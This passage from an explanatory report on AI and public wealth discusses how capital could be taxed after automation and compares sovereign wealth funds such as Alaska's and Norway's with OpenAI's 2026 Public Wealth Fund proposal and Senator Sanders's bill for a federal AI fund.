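| Tax on consumption, paid out | Spreads income somewhat | Same, but misses output that machines use themselves |
| Tax on use of AI software (a "token tax"), paid out | Helps at first, then fades | Almost nothing |

The token tax does badly because software's share of income falls to zero in the model. If that share settled at about a tenth, as it could in the earlier example, the tax would keep raising some money.

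The permits come from a plan by the AI Futures Project, in which countries cap the total production of robots and chips and auction the right to build them. Companies would pay before building anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits. But the cap works only if every important country keeps to it.

A 100% tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, would pay people the same as equal ownership of all capital. But the current owners would still hold the capital, and Growiec and colleagues expect them to hide income, move capital abroad and lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. They call this speculative, but owners already do all of these things.

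### Why capital is hard to tax

Most countries already tax capital income at lower rates than wages, because investors can build the next factory somewhere else. Trammell and Patel expect this to get worse after automation. Robot factories won't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps including international waters or space.

Capital moves to low-tax countries more quickly when growth is fast. Suppose an investor has $100 of equipment in each of two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year.

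Equipment that wears out quickly has the same effect. Suppose the return is still 5%, but equipment loses 30% of its value each year, Albrecht's figure for AI hardware. After one year, the high-tax country has $70 of equipment left and the other has $140, even though no machines have been shipped between them.

Governments can tax companies according to where they sell instead of where they build. One proposal in Growiec and colleagues' survey would base each firm's contribution to a citizens' fund on its domestic sales. This should work well while a country has customers that companies don't want to lose, but it would work less well for a poor country whose people had lost their wages.

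Land can't leave or shrink when a government taxes it. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, because nobody will want to own an acre that rents for $100 a year once the tax passes $100. Natural resources, excluding city land, earn about 5% of world income, while rich countries collect about a third of national income in tax. Assessors also have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system. A land tax is a good tax, but for a long time it would raise too little to stop the gap between fortunes from widening.

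### A worldwide tax and its cost in growth

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital in every country at once, because only a tax that takes a larger share from larger fortunes would stop the most patient savers from ending up owning nearly everything. They also consider a simpler flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally. In an economy where growth comes from capital alone, the flat tax wouldn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share whenever people spend, but it wouldn't prevent that concentration of ownership.

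They think the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is to spread capital itself, and that state ownership of everything would be more efficient if people cared only about income.

Their most practical suggestion is to tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment at birth. People care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own spending, and about half of what they leave is money they had kept for their own use. Taxing inheritances should therefore do less to discourage saving than taxing people while they are alive.

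The main objection to taxing capital is that it slows growth. In the earlier example of robots that build robots, owners reinvest a fifth of their income, and the stock of hardware grows by 40% a year before wear and 30% after it. If a tax took half of the owners' income and the people who received the money spent all of it, growth after wear would fall to 10%. A 10% tax would cut it only to 26%.

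The 50% tax pays out five times as much as the 10% tax at first, but the 10% tax overtakes it after about 12 years and pays out six times as much after 25. People with no other income would need enough to live on in the meantime, so the best rate would depend on how poor they were when wages disappeared.

How much the tax slows growth depends partly on who spends the money. If a public fund reinvested a fifth of the tax revenue, growth in this example would stay at 30%. Owners might still save less because they would keep less of the return, and no fund could fix that completely.

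International agreement is the weakest part of the plan. Today a tax haven has few workers, so its real economy stays small and larger countries can easily threaten it. If capital could grow without workers, the haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make treaties easier to monitor and enforce, but they call the hope tenuous.

### Alaska and Norway

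Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, built on oil, whose principal cannot be spent. Six trustees appointed by the governor oversee the fund. It holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that cites Alaska as a precedent.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid each resident a yearly dividend. It was $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-off payment for energy costs), $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much in 1982 as in 2025.

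The principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund has survived because the state constitution protects it, but only an ordinary law protects the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. But after oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers could set the amount annually. Since 2018, lawmakers have used most of the yearly withdrawal for the state budget. Alaskans without jobs would find it hard to live on a payment that can fall by 60% in a year.

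Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2 trillion or roughly $350,000 per Norwegian, pays for public services and gives citizens no dividends. Governments have mostly followed a rule of spending the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3% a year, which covers around a quarter of the budget. The finance ministry sets the fund's mandate, parliament has to approve major changes, and a separate arm of the central bank invests the money. The fund buys only foreign assets and may hold no more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares. A ministry separately holds the state's two-thirds stake in Equinor, Norway's main oil company.

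These limits keep the fund out of domestic politics, but not out of all politics. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions during a review, after the finance minister warned that the exclusions might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

Both funds also had an easier start than an AI fund would have. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that they drew on resources the governments already owned or controlled (reported by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Oil fields also can't move, which helps Norway tax oil profits at 78%.

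### OpenAI's offer and President Trump's interest

OpenAI proposed an American version on 6 April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports. OpenAI's policy paper called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The paper also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder.

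OpenAI had reportedly been discussing the fund with White House officials for more than a year. It offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares, so that taxpayers would pay nothing (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). By early July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that every leading AI company contribute 5% (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

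In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, without mentioning AI. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that the public could become partners in the AI revolution and that it would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes. He was still exploring the idea on 22 June (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Vice President Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution", meaning ownership stakes, to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*).

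Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out" in June, although the company had suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Elon Musk prefers federal cheques, which would leave ownership unchanged.

The government already has shares in other industries. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But it has no national fund to hold such shares. DeHaven says an executive order can't create one, so Congress would have to act.

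### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the company, including half of any class of shares with extra votes. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and says a 5% payout would give every American more than $1,000 a year.

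People might not receive that much, because Congress would have to approve the payments and could spend the money on health care or housing instead. The dividend would be about as secure as Alaska's. The bill also bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and most large technology companies pay dividends of well under 1% of their share price. At half a percent, the fund would receive about $100 per person. Companies could pay out more, but then they would have less to invest. A 5% stake in the same companies, closer to what Altman suggested, would be worth about $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that would also give each person about $100.

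Sanders's office describes the tax as one-time, but the Treasury would also receive half of any shares issued later. To sell $10 of new shares to an investor, a company would have to give the Treasury another $10 worth. Companies would probably borrow instead of issuing shares, or pay staff less in stock. Firms such as Google would also have to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, whereas the telephone company AT&T took about two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s.

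Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for neglect or misconduct. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as financial solvency. The fund's representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit without fear of lawsuits. With half of the votes, the fund could block any proposal and, since many small shareholders never vote, usually pass one. This puts it at the most controlling end of Trammell and Ho's scale for wealth funds.

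The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill*, suggested that more sponsors or committee action would show that lawmakers were taking it seriously. BillTrack50 (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor and the referral as the last action. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

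### Two kinds of critic

Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, called Sanders's plan a "war on building startups in America" and wrote that "Asset seizure is evil." Analysts quoted by The Center Square warned that companies would move abroad. To prevent this, the bill would keep taxing a company that moves if its managers or most of its shareholders stay the same. That might keep existing companies from leaving, but it would not stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

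DeHaven's objection applies to Trump's idea as well. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and DeHaven doubts that it could do any of this neutrally as a part-owner. A safety regulator who delayed a new model would cut the value of the public's own fund. A president could also use the fund's votes to punish a company that had criticised him. The rules on appointments would make this harder but not impossible.

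Critics who suspect a disguised bailout have the opposite worry, that the government would be too kind to the companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Tech Policy Press sees OpenAI's paper as marketing presented as policy. Giving away 5% of a company would be a good deal for its owners if it persuaded the government never to let the company fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money, and would face pressure to do so once every household expected a yearly payment.

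A fund designed like Norway's would address much of both complaints. It would hold small stakes in thousands of companies around the world, so no single firm could count on its protection, and it would rarely have enough votes to run one. The public would get income from AI but hardly any say over it. The public would also lose some of the insurance that AI shares in particular could provide. Korinek and Lockwood, two economists in Growiec and colleagues' survey, see those shares as insurance because they would pay most in the futures where AI had replaced the most work.

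Giving the shares directly to citizens would meet DeHaven's objection better than any public fund, because politicians would not control them. It might not satisfy the other critics. People living on AI dividends could press their government to protect the companies that paid them, just as homeowners often press their councils to block new building that could lower the price of their houses.
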